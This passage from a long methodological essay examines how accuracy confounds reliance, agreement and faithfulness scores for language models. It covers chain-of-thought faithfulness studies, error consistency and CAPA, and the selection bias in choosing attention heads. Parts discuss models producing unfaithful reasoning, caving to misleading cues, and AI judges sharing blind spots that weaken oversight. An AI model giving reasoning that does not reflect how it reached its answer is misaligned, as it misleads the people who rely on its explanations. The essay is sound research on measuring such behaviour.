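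The ratio B/A compares models fairly only if equally reliant models lose the same fraction of their accuracy. If the removal lowers every model's accuracy by 20 points, the ratio rises with accuracy, from 0.50 for a model at 40% to 0.75 for one at 80%. If it halves each model's margin above chance, the ratio falls with accuracy, as in the table. Noise in A also affects the ratio, because noise that raises A lowers B/A. If A and B vary independently by the same small percentage, A and B/A correlate at about −0.71. The same caution applies to the frequency-filter ratios of Gavrikov and Keuper.

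The ratio fails worst for models that guess. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that an untrained model answering at random has the same accuracy with and without the disturbance, so its ratio is a perfect 1. The paper therefore compares ratios only between models of similar original accuracy. This is sensible, but it rules out correlating the ratio with accuracy.

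Chance accuracy matters less when models write their own answers. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) added irrelevant numerical conditions to mathematics problems and measured "spurious reliance" as (A − B)/A. Guessing rarely solves such problems, so chance accuracy is close to zero. However, the score is still 1 − B/A, so luck in A still affects it.

### Dividing by the margin above chance

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, allow for guessing. If c is chance accuracy, the share of performance a model retains is

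(B − c) / (A − c).

This correction is right if a model's answers are either reliably correct or picked at random, with each option equally likely, and if removing the feature turns some fraction of the reliably correct answers into random picks. The retained share is then one minus that fraction, whatever the model's accuracy.

When accuracy is near chance, the denominator is so small that the score becomes very noisy. With 400 questions and independent errors, the retained share would have a standard error of about 0.5 in the first row of the table above and about 0.04 in the last row.

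Models also don't guess evenly. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all nouns from MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the items. Judged by raw accuracy, it had kept only 22% of its margin over chance. They then removed any constant preference for one answer by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest, and the figure rose to 49%. Some accuracies also fell below chance, which makes the retained share negative and therefore meaningless as a share.

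Even without these problems, the choice between difference and share can reverse the conclusion. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report results for nine systems on ANLI, a harder test of the same kind, written to fool strong models. Across the nine, the share of its margin that a system keeps without nouns correlates with its original accuracy at about +0.8, and the number of points it loses, worked out from the same figures, correlates at about +0.95. Both correlations are rough because the scoring varied a little between systems. The more accurate systems therefore tend to lose more points when the nouns are removed, but also to keep a larger share of their margin. Whether better models rely more on nouns depends on which of these measures the researcher counts as reliance.

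### Oldham's method

Oldham proposed correlating the difference with the average of the two scores, (A + B)/2, instead of with A. The cross terms cancel, which leaves

Cov(A − B, A + B) = Var(A) − Var(B).

The average of A and B is uncorrelated with their difference exactly when A and B have equal variance, however closely they are related. A guide for psychologists, MRC CBU's *An unbiased method of assessing the influence of baseline on change*, illustrates this with ten pairs of random numbers. The difference between the two numbers had a correlation of 0.60 with the first number and 0.16 with their average.

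Oldham's method therefore tests whether removing the feature changes the spread between models. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, prefer to look at the ratio of the variances directly. Using Oldham's method to correct benchmark scores depends on three assumptions, each of which can easily fail.

It assumes that the errors in A and B have the same variance. But with 400 questions, the standard error is 1.5 points at 90% accuracy and 2.5 points at 50%, which matters when the models are similar.

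Oldham's method also assumes that loss doesn't vary between models for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Suppose true accuracies have an SD of ten points and true losses an SD of five, and the two are uncorrelated. The variation in loss makes B more spread out than A, so Oldham's correlation is −0.24 instead of zero. Chiolero and colleagues attribute this to the method measuring how loss relates to the midpoint between the two scores, not to the starting point.

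Finally, it assumes that the scale has no limits. A floor narrows the spread of B and produces a positive correlation, as a ceiling does in the stroke data. In the comparison by Han and colleagues, where A is about twice as spread out as B, Oldham's correlation would also be strongly positive. VUMC Biostatistics suggests taking logarithms of the scores first when a trend remains, but this turns the difference into log(A/B), which makes the same assumption as the ratio.

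Chiolero and colleagues had better results with Blomqvist's method, which uses a separate estimate of the noise in A to correct the slope of change on starting value. In their simulations of children's body mass index, the method recovered the true relationship on average, provided the noise estimate was accurate. But the simulations assumed that the errors in A and B were independent, which is not the case when both scores come from the same questions. The method would also leave the floor in place, even if it corrected the slope perfectly.

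### When better models really do lose more

A larger loss in better models can still be real. Goldsmith and colleagues repeat Oldham's argument that a spread doesn't change unless something changes it. If removing the feature brings the models' scores closer together by more than noise explains, the removal affected strong and weak models differently. That difference can matter in practice. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) found that models trained to reason about an image in steps lost accuracy faster than standard models as the images got worse, though they usually stayed ahead at every level of damage. Anyone who works with poor photographs should therefore expect a smaller advantage from these models.

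A − B is the result of an experiment on one model's input, and it shows that the model's accuracy on those items depends on the feature. Comparing A − B across models does not show that greater reliance on the feature explains the better models' accuracy, because nobody has made a model rely more on it and checked whether its accuracy rose. Tennant and colleagues show that, without random assignment, analysing differences from a starting value can even give an effect the wrong sign. Chen and colleagues came closer to a proper test when they retrained models with a penalty on the specialised attention.

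In the length study, the longest option is usually wrong, so a model that relies on length should become more accurate when the researcher makes all options equally long. A natural reliance score is the gain in accuracy, B − A. Here coupling could work in the other direction and make the score's correlation with A negative. If A and B correlate at 0.9 and have the same spread, the expected correlation between the gain and A is only −0.22. If equal lengths also narrow the spread between models by a fifth, it is −0.63, slightly stronger than the −0.6 in the study. Weaker models would have gained more from the change, but they also had more questions left to get right.

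## Agreement scores that rise with accuracy

Some reliance scores count how often two answers to the same question agree, instead of subtracting one accuracy from another. The two answers may come from one model before and after a change to the input, or from two different models. The flip rate in *Belief-Sim* is of this kind, since it is 1 minus the agreement. Calculating such a score doesn't require the answer key, but the score is not independent of accuracy. Each question has only one right answer, so two sets of mostly right answers must mostly agree.

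### The least possible agreement

Suppose one set of answers has accuracy a and the other has accuracy b. Their errors cover at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the items, even if the two sets never go wrong on the same item. On all remaining items both are right, so

agreement ≥ a + b − 1.

Agreement also cannot exceed 1 − |a − b|, because one set must be right where the other is wrong on at least a fraction |a − b| of the items. When both accuracies are 0.9, agreement lies between 0.8 and 1, but when both are 0.4, it can be anything from 0 to 1.

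Typical agreement rises with accuracy too. With four options, independent errors and wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options,

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/3.

Agreement is 0.28 when both accuracies are 0.4 and 0.81 when both are 0.9. It rises faster at higher accuracies. Raising both accuracies from 0.25 to 0.4 adds only 3 points of agreement, while raising them from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 16.

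In the length study, a researcher might make all options equally long and count the answers that change. A model with 90% accuracy before and after can change at most 20% of its answers. If errors before and after were unrelated, that model would change 19% of its answers, and a model with 40% accuracy would change 72%. The less accurate model would then seem to rely more on length even if neither model used it. This can't happen if the models' answers never change, because they would then score zero at any accuracy. But if rewriting the options changes some answers for reasons other than length, less accurate models can change far more of their answers.

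### Unchanged answers as a sign of unfaithful reasoning

Language models often answer better if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues looked for reasoning that a model writes after its conclusion is fixed. They argued that if the model gives the same answer without the reasoning, the reasoning may still be faithful, but there is no strong reason to believe it is.

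The study's main test cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked a model with 175 billion parameters for its answer. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on ARC-Easy. However, the model was 96% accurate on ARC-Easy both with and without reasoning, so its answers could not have changed on more than about 8% of the questions. There was no such limit on AQuA, where accuracy was 28% without reasoning and 43% with it. Across the study's eight benchmarks, the overall score for dependence on the reasoning has a correlation of −0.94 with accuracy without reasoning, calculated from the published figures.

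To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues counted unchanged answers. The share fell as models grew to 13 billion parameters, then rose in larger ones. They concluded that only models of a certain capability, and no higher, seem to reason faithfully on a given task. If so, anyone who needs faithful explanations might have to accept a less accurate model.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on the same eight tests with three families of open models: Llama 2, FLAN-T5 and Pythia DPO. Some of the smallest models had the highest unfaithfulness scores. Pythia DPO with 70 million parameters gave the same answer with and without reasoning on every ARC-Easy question they tested, although its accuracy was only 22.8%, probably because it tended to choose one letter. Without reasoning, it scored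 100% on TruthfulQA, where the right answer was always option A, but 26% after the researchers shuffled the options.

To correct for this habit, they divided by a second measure of agreement:

normalised unfaithfulness = U / N.

U is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. N is the share on which it picks the same letter, without reasoning, after the options are shuffled. Before normalisation, unfaithfulness had almost no linear relation to accuracy, with an R² (the share of variation that a straight line accounts for) of 0.025. After normalisation, R² was 0.740.

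Much of this change follows from the formula. A model that always picks A has U = 1 and N = 1, so it scores 1. A model that guesses evenly has U = N = 0.25 and also scores 1. A capable model follows the content of the options, so after a shuffle it picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time. With 90% accuracy and independent errors, it would score about 0.813/0.25, or 3.3. With 40% accuracy, it would score about 1.1. In the raw scores, weak models that favored one letter ranked alongside the most capable models, which obscured the link with accuracy. Dividing by N moved these weak models to the bottom of the scale.

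Bentham and colleagues also tried a more direct correction, shuffling the options differently for the two conditions and comparing the content of the answers. This raised R² to 0.862. The table gives some of their ARC-Easy results from this version, as percentages. The values in the two middle columns come from the formulas above, with every question treated as having four options.

| Model | Accuracy without / with reasoning | Least possible agreement | Expected with independent errors | Observed agreement |
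|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 25.4 / 26.4 | 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| FLAN-T5 783M | 53.4 / 57.5 | 10.9 | 37.3 | 46.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 74.7 / 71.0 | 45.8 | 55.5 | 67.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.6 / 79.0 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 75.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 91.6 / 91.1 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.2 |

Observed agreement rises by 22 points from the smallest Llama 2 model to the largest, and expected agreement rises by 28. Higher accuracy is therefore more than enough to explain why the largest model looks the least faithful.

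### Do abler models need the reasoning less?

The link with accuracy could still be real. A model that answers 96% of questions correctly without written reasoning doesn't need it for most of them. Lanham and colleagues suggest that models rely on reasoning more when they can't do the task without it. Bentham and colleagues suggest that more capable models may hold in their weights the information that the reasoning steps contain. On either account, unchanged answers would become more common as accuracy rises, so counting them cannot distinguish a real change in reliance from the increase in agreement that higher accuracy produces by itself.

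A model that doesn't need the reasoning to reach its answer may still use it. Testing this requires changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. A model that follows its reasoning should then often reach a wrong answer, even if it does well without reasoning. High ability no longer guarantees high agreement, because accuracy after the mistake can fall to zero. The results were still much the same, with the effect of the mistakes correlating at −0.95 with accuracy without reasoning across the eight tests.

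This is the study's best evidence that the model relies less on written reasoning when it doesn't need it. But the evidence comes from one model on eight tests, and the model may sometimes have corrected the mistake in the text that followed. Its answer would then stay the same even though it was using the reasoning. Such corrections are probably more common on easy tasks. A stricter version of the experiment would supply the complete faulty reasoning and ask for an answer immediately.

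Other interventions change the information stored in the model. Bentham and colleagues propose locating the weights that store the information in each reasoning step, then comparing the damage from altering those weights with the damage from altering random ones. If the answer depends on the stored information, altering the located weights should do more damage. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a related method that makes a model unlearn individual reasoning steps and checks whether its prediction changes. Such tests could show that a capable model uses the same steps internally even when it does not need to write them down.

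Comparing models of equal accuracy also avoids the problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. The agreement bound cannot explain this drop, because accuracy did not change. The paper's own measure, applied to 16 leading models, distinguishes whether a reasoning step is necessary for the answer from whether it is sufficient. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is deleted, that is mainly evidence about whether the reasoning was necessary.

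### Newer evidence on faithfulness and accuracy

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find a weaker or less regular link. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares accuracy with the share of unfaithful reasoning on four datasets and finds that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily come with better faithfulness. It also sorts answers by whether they are correct and whether their reasoning is faithful. Larger or stronger models can be more accurate and still produce a substantial share of unfaithful reasoning.

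*RFEval* (2026) gives models reasoning that argues for a wrong answer. A model that follows this reasoning counts as faithful even though its answer is wrong. Faithfulness and accuracy show a shallow trend across combinations of model and task, but the trend disappears after an adjustment for differences between models and between tasks. The remaining correlation is 0.09 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.31), which is good evidence against a strong link in this setting. Because the adjustment removes overall differences between models, the result does not show whether more capable models are generally less faithful.

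*SpatialChain* (2026) scores the quality of models' written reasoning about space by its word overlap with reference reasoning. Across nine models, this score has a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy. Two of the models had received special training that taught them the style of the reference reasoning and also made them the most accurate. Without those two, the correlation is 0.45, and seven models are too few to distinguish that from zero.

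*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) looks most closely at images. It tests models that zoom in on parts of a picture while reasoning and add the enlarged crops to their chain of thought. On V\* Bench, which asks about small details in large pictures, inserting mistakes into the text lowered the accuracy of two existing models by 13.1 and 8.2 points. Replacing the crops with wrong parts of the picture lowered accuracy by only 1.1 and 1.6 points. These effects are differences in accuracy, so they have the problems of such scores.

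The team also scored the crops separately by asking GPT-4o to answer each question from the crops alone. They then trained a model to choose small crops that contained enough information. On V\* Bench, this model had the most informative crops and the highest accuracy, 91.1%. On HR-Bench 4K, another test with large images, its crops were again the most informative, but its accuracy was the lowest of the three models, at about 72% against 76%. Liu and colleagues report no consistent relationship between faithfulness and accuracy. With so few models, they could easily have missed a moderate one, but their results don't fit a rule that more accurate models are always less faithful.

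Across models, the link with accuracy is strong when researchers count unchanged answers and weak or irregular when they score the reasoning in other ways. We would expect this pattern if arithmetic produced much of the original link. However, the newer studies also use different models and tasks, and none applies both kinds of score to one large set of models.

### Subtracting the agreement expected from accuracy

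Researchers who compare models with one another have tried to remove the effect of accuracy from the score itself. Their usual starting point is error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. It counts the items on which both are right or both are wrong, then subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where expected = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

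Two independent observers with 95% accuracy agree on 90.5% of items in this sense, and their error consistency is zero.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, improved on this score because they wanted to know whether AI models share blind spots. If they do, one model may fail to notice another's mistakes. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident the models are. Their replacement, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, keeps the same outer formula but redefines both terms:

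observed = average over questions of the sum, over options, of p₁(option) × p₂(option)

expected = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models give to an option, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. If each model puts all its probability on one of four options, the second line reduces to the formula for expected agreement given earlier. A CAPA of zero means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would.

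This version of CAPA gives 0.26, 0.28 and 0.34 for the three sizes of Llama 2 when applied to their answers with and without reasoning. The differences between the sizes looked much larger in raw agreement.

Even so, CAPA rose with accuracy on both of the large tests in Goel and colleagues' study. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. They conclude that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. They also correlated the scores that AI judges gave to other models with the CAPA between judge and model. The correlation averaged 0.84, but it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after they controlled for the judged model's accuracy, so accuracy explained part of the link but not all of it.

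### When some questions are harder than others

CAPA's baseline assumes that an independent model is equally likely to be right on every question. Real questions differ in difficulty, and two models may both succeed on the easy ones and fail on the hard ones without sharing anything else. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that error consistency equals

2 × Cov / (1 − expected),

where Cov is the covariance, across items, between the two observers' right-or-wrong results. In the notation used earlier for sampling error, this covariance is the variance of the difficulty term d plus the covariance of the two models' residuals. Difficulty doesn't cancel here, because the comparison runs across items. Even if the residuals are unrelated, the score is positive whenever difficulty varies.

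The same happens with CAPA. Suppose half the questions in a four-option test are easy and half are hard. The two models in each pair have the same accuracy as each other on each half, and their answers are independent given a question's difficulty.

| Accuracy on easy half | Accuracy on hard half | Overall accuracy | Agreement | Expected from accuracy | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 25% | 30% | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.00 |
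| 75% | 35% | 55% | 0.423 | 0.370 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 45% | 70% | 0.603 | 0.520 | 0.17 |

CAPA rises with accuracy even though the models in each pair share nothing except the questions. Weak models are close to guessing on every question, so difficulty hardly affects them. Better models get more of the easy questions right than the hard ones, and the same questions are easy for both models in a pair. At still higher accuracy, CAPA can fall again, dropping to 0.06 if both models answer 99% of the easy half and 81% of the hard half correctly. But Goel and colleagues chose tests that leading models had not saturated, where difficulty still matters considerably.

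"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" checked whether question difficulty could explain why CAPA rises with accuracy. It grouped questions by the share of models that answered correctly and found about the same average CAPA in each group, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. This is some evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, since it should matter less among questions of similar difficulty. But the paper averaged over models of all capabilities, so the check doesn't show whether CAPA still rises with accuracy within each group.

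Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, included question difficulty in the baseline. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. It predicts the chance of a right answer from both. They then measured how strongly the remaining errors correlated between each pair of models. Their data covered 72 models on 14,042 MMLU questions and 451 models on 11,994 questions from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With difficulty included, the correlations between models became much smaller, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

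This correction can also hide real similarity, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it look hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlations between them shrank to the level of noise. As they added models from other developers, the correlations reappeared. The same thing happened with 40 closely related classifiers trained to predict people's income. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

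For the MMLU models, the results don't show whether the models are independent or too alike for the method to detect their dependence. On MMLU-Pro, where the models are more varied, two groups remain that seem to reflect who built the models rather than the subject of the questions. The paper takes this as a sign of some real similarity. CAPA therefore probably overstates how much models share beyond difficulty, but these data don't show by how much.

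Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, used CAPA to compare a single model's answers to the same questions in 20 languages. Larger and more accurate models had higher scores, which the authors interpreted as greater consistency. Translated questions keep most of their difficulty, so difficulty may account for part of this rise. Difficulty does not as easily explain why models were mostly more similar to themselves across languages than to other models in the same language, because both comparisons used the same underlying questions.

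### Why new items are not enough

Measuring agreement on one half of a benchmark and accuracy on the other removes the sampling error that the two scores share, but not the bound. A model that is 90% accurate on one half, with and without the change to its input, will be about 90% accurate on the other, so its agreement there still can't fall much below 80%. A fresh set of ARC-Easy questions would give nearly the same figures for the Llama 2 models. New questions would also vary in difficulty, so CAPA would still have that problem.

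In the length study, a count of changed answers could therefore correlate negatively with accuracy no matter how many new questions the researcher uses. To learn whether the better models rely less on length, the researcher could compare models of equal accuracy. The researcher could also lengthen a wrong answer choice and count how often each model switches to it, since even a very accurate model can fail that test on every question.

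## Heads and questions chosen by looking at the model's answers

A researcher may test a model by lengthening a wrong option and counting how often the model switches to it. The model can switch from a right answer only if it first gave one, so researchers usually count only the questions it first answered correctly, and these differ from one model to the next. The researcher may also search inside the model for a component that responds to the long option, and will probably find one after trying a few hundred. In both cases, the model's own answers help determine what the researcher measures.

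The study of cues by Gupta and colleagues is a useful example because they encountered all of these problems and reported most of them.

### What an attention head does

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers that each contain several attention heads. For every token, a head gives a weight to that token and to each earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head then adds information from those tokens to the model's representation of the current token, in proportion to the weights. A head "attends" to the tokens with large weights.

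Some heads specialise. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes heads in BERT, an early language model, that attend to the direct objects of verbs, and others that attend to the determiners of nouns. When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, induction heads raise the probability of the token that followed it. These heads emerge at the same point in training as the model gets sharply better at learning from its prompt.

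Gupta and colleagues score the attention heads they call "readers" by how often each head's largest attention weight falls on the letter of the wrong option that a cue suggests. A model "caves" if the cue makes it switch from the right answer to that option.

### An attention score that contains the answer

The cued letter also appears outside the cue, in the option labels and usually in the instruction that lists the possible answers. To see how much attention to it merely reflects the answer the model is about to give, Gupta and colleagues looked at questions with no cue. The readers' largest weight fell on the letter a cue would have named 22% to 47% of the time when the model answered with that letter, and 4% of the time when it answered correctly. With the cue present, the figures were 66% to 91% when the model caved and 14% to 18% when it resisted. So a good part of the difference in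 attention between caving and resisting exists even without a cue.

This is enough to produce a strong correlation between checkpoints. If a model either caves or resists on each question, then

attention rate = caving rate × attention rate when caving + (1 − caving rate) × attention rate when resisting.

Suppose the two attention rates on the right are 80% when the model caves and 16% when it doesn't, in every checkpoint. The overall attention rate is then 29% for a checkpoint that caves on 20% of questions and 67% for one that caves on 80%. All checkpoints lie on a straight line, so the correlation between caving and attention is exactly 1. The line is the same whether attention to the letter causes the caving or the forming answer causes the attention.

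As with agreement scores, measuring the two on separate halves of the questions would not help, because a checkpoint that caves more on one half will also cave more on the other.

Another result suggests that information about the coming answer spreads widely through a model. Gupta and colleagues tried to distinguish questions where the model caved from questions where it resisted, using only attention to the cued letter. They report the probability that a random caved question scores higher than a random resisted one, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. This probability was between 0.91 and 0.995 in five models. In a sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, two heads already known to affect caving reached 0.869, but a classifier trained on the outputs of random heads reached 0.868.

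The letter score counts attention to the letter wherever it appears. Between the last two training stages of OLMo-2-7B, this score and the caving rate both rose, but total attention to the cue's text fell slightly. Gupta and colleagues suggest that in this case the letter score may partly reflect attention to the chosen answer.

They therefore base their causal claims on interventions, which they judge by the model's answers. In the main intervention, they gave the model a prompt with a cue but replaced the outputs of eight heads with the outputs those heads produce without the cue. In three models, this restored the right answer in 69% to 92% of the cases where the cue had led the model to a wrong one. Replacing the outputs of random sets of eight heads restored it in at most 8%.

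Gupta and colleagues also tested the attention score directly, using checkpoints from before and after the final stage of training. They scaled the readers' attention to the cue in one checkpoint until its score matched the other's. In Tulu-3-8B the score changed as intended, but the cue's effect on the answer moved no closer to the other checkpoint's. In OLMo-2-7B the effect moved a little over a third of the way. The same adjustment in the six layers just below the readers moved it 75% to 99% of the way in both models. The readers' attention can therefore be a good indicator of caving without being what controls it.

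### Three correlations from one study

In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues compare attention with caving across 15 checkpoints of five models. For each checkpoint, they searched a fixed band of layers and picked the head that attended most to the cue. That head's attention to the cued letter correlated with caving at 0.96.

The 15 include base models, which have only learned to predict text, and ten post-trained checkpoints, which have had further training as assistants. Among the ten post-trained checkpoints alone, the correlation was 0.58 (p = 0.08). When the researchers chose the head once, on the base model, and kept it for later checkpoints, the correlation across ten checkpoints was −0.47.

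The change in checkpoints is enough to explain the correlation's fall from 0.96 to 0.58, because the rule for choosing heads stayed the same. The base models and the post-trained models form two clusters far apart on both scores, which produces a high correlation almost regardless of how the checkpoints are arranged within each cluster.

The fall from 0.96 to −0.47 is harder to interpret because both the head and the set of checkpoints changed. Gupta and colleagues do not say which ten checkpoints they used. If they used the post-trained ones, the right comparison is between 0.58 and −0.47, and that difference comes from the choice of head. If the ten include base models, the effects of the two changes can't be separated, and the choice of head might even favour a negative correlation. A head picked because it attends strongly to the cue in the base model will tend to have a high score there,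 and base models cave least in this comparison.

The two smaller correlations are imprecise. The usual formula gives 95% intervals of about −0.08 to 0.89 for the first and −0.85 to 0.23 for the second. The formula treats checkpoints of the same model as independent, which they are not. The correlation of −0.47 is therefore poor evidence that attention and caving are inversely related, but it shows that the correlation of 0.96 does not carry over to a head fixed in advance.

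Choosing a new head for each checkpoint makes the score more likely to reflect the model's answer. When a model is about to answer B, many heads may attend to B, and the search picks the one that attends to it most. The choice of questions adds to the problem, because they were all ones on which an already post-trained model had caved. The final checkpoint of each family therefore caves on nearly all of them.

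There is also a reasonable case for choosing the head again at each checkpoint, because training can move a function from one head to another. Measuring only the head chosen on the base model could then miss a mechanism that still exists elsewhere. A fairer procedure would use one set of questions to choose each checkpoint's head by the effect of intervening on it, then compare that head's attention with caving on a new set.

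### The dispute over brain scans

Neuroscientists have argued about a similar problem. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that studies often reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality scores. They argued that neither measure was reliable enough to produce correlations that high. If two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, for example, noise should shrink even a perfect correlation to about 0.75.

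Vul and colleagues attributed inflated correlations between brain activity and personality to selection. A brain scan records activity at thousands of locations. A researcher can correlate activity at each location with personality, keep the locations whose correlations exceed a threshold, and report the average correlation among those. Locations where noise happened to strengthen the correlation are more likely to pass, so the average is too high. According to Discover's *"Voodoo Correlations" in fMRI*, Vul and colleagues found this problem in 28 of the 52 papers they considered, and those papers tended to report higher correlations.

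The same arithmetic applies to heads. Suppose a researcher has thirty fine-tuned versions of the smallest GPT-2, which has 144 heads, and no head's attention is related to caving. If the heads vary independently, the strongest of the 144 correlations between attention and caving will typically have an absolute value of about 0.5.

New questions may not reveal the mistake. Like a split into random halves, they remove the part of the correlation that comes from noise in the choice of questions. But if the researcher has measured both attention and caving precisely, the correlation comes from a coincidence among the thirty versions of the model, and it will still be about 0.5 on any number of new questions. Only new versions of the model would bring it back to zero on average.

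*Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), a reply to Vul and colleagues, argued that searching the whole brain is a valid single step for finding regions with a reliable link to personality. It accepted that selection inflates the size of the correlations, but put the bias at only about 0.12.

Yarkoni (2009) agreed with Vul and colleagues that the correlations were grossly inflated, but blamed the combination of small samples and strict thresholds. With 20 people and a threshold of p < 0.001, a correlation must exceed about 0.68 to be significant, so every significant correlation will be at least that large, even if the true value is 0.3. His simulations suggested that the inflation could be worse than Vul and colleagues had estimated.

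These positions are easier to reconcile than the tone of the debate suggests. A strict threshold limits how often a search reports a link where none exists, so it can support the claim that some region or head is linked to the outcome. But the correlation measured for the selected region or head is still a biased estimate, and in a small sample a stricter threshold makes the estimate worse. *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009) called the problem a type of selection bias, "neither new nor unique to fMRI".

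Researchers often call this kind of reuse "double dipping" or circular analysis. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to a blanket ban on using data twice. It quotes an earlier definition by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, under which reuse invalidates a test only if the test statistic depends on the selection criterion when there is no real effect. Choosing a head by its correlation with caving and then reporting that correlation is invalid under this definition. Choosing a head by its attention and then measuring how disabling it changes the answers is much safer, even on the same questions, because strong attention doesn't guarantee that disabling the head will have any effect.

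### Attention to word meanings during training

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used both correlation and disabling on the same set of sentences to study how models resolve ambiguous nouns. For example, "lamb" refers to food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and to an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb".

They scored performance on 504 pairs of such sentences, using existing human ratings of how closely related the two meanings were. For each pair, they measured the distance between the model's two representations of the noun. The score is the share of the variation in human ratings that this distance explains (R²). On the same sentences, they measured how strongly each head attended from the noun to the adjective. They tracked both measures through the training of Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, which have 14 million and 410 million parameters.

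In both models, performance jumped around training steps 1,000 to 2,000 of 143,000. Attention to the adjective increased at about the same time in some heads, most clearly in two in the third layer of the smaller model. Changes in the attention of certain heads accounted for up to 77% of the variance in performance over training.

A head's attention and the model's performance both rise during training, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. The logarithm of the training step alone accounts for about 85% of the variance in performance. If attention follows the logarithm of the step equally closely and has no other connection to performance, it will still account for about 72% of that variance. Comparing changes between successive checkpoints would remove a steady trend, but the two could still change at the same time by coincidence, because many abilities develop in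 this early period.

Rivière and Trott went further by altering the sentences. In some, they inserted a phrase between adjective and noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". They also wrote sentences in which another part of speech determines the meaning, such as the verb in "He filed the case". Finally, they disabled the chosen heads by setting the weights that determine where a head attends to zero, and compared the damage with the effect of disabling other heads in the same layers.

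| | Pythia-14M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 24 | 384 |
| Final performance (R²) | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Phrase inserted before the noun | One of the two heads still attends to the adjective; the other attends to "of" | Several heads still attend to the adjective |
| Meaning settled by another part of speech | Mostly different heads respond | Some of the same heads respond |
| Extra loss of R² from disabling the chosen heads | 0.03 in the best layer | 0.001 averaged over layers; none in the best layer |

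The two tests rank the models differently. In the larger model, attention generalises well to new sentences, but disabling six of the most consistent heads barely affects performance. In the smaller model, attention depends on the exact form of the sentence, yet disabling the two heads lowers performance more than disabling the control heads does, by about a fifth of the intact model's performance. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model has many heads with overlapping functions, so others can compensate when some are disabled.

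Rivière and Trott chose the six heads in the larger model using an index with five components, one of which was how closely a head's attention had followed performance on the original sentences. Any correlation with performance reported for these heads on those sentences would therefore be too high. But selecting heads this way could not guarantee that disabling them would do damage, and in the best layer, disabling them did no more damage than disabling the control heads.

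Nobody had collected human ratings for the altered sentences, so Rivière and Trott could test whether attention generalised to them but not whether performance did. Their results therefore don't show whether the link between attention and performance would hold on new sentences.

They also examined nine more copies of the smaller model, trained from different random seeds. Performance developed similarly in all of them, but the head with the strongest attention to the adjective was in the third layer in about half of the copies and in the fourth in the others. A researcher comparing copies therefore can't pick "layer 3, head 2" in one and measure the same head in the rest. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models develop during training, cites this variation and notes that most studies of mechanisms examine a single model.

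### Finding heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another

Several recent studies separate the search for heads from the test. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Pythia models prefer the repeated name for a period early in training. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the right name above the wrong one on only 32% of prompts.

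To find the heads responsible, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in turn on one set of prompts and kept the heads whose replacement helped. They ranked these on a second set and did not change the list after that. They calculated an average output for each chosen head on a third set, in which no name was repeated. They then replaced the heads' outputs with these averages on a fourth set, whose names and sentence templates had not been used in the earlier steps.

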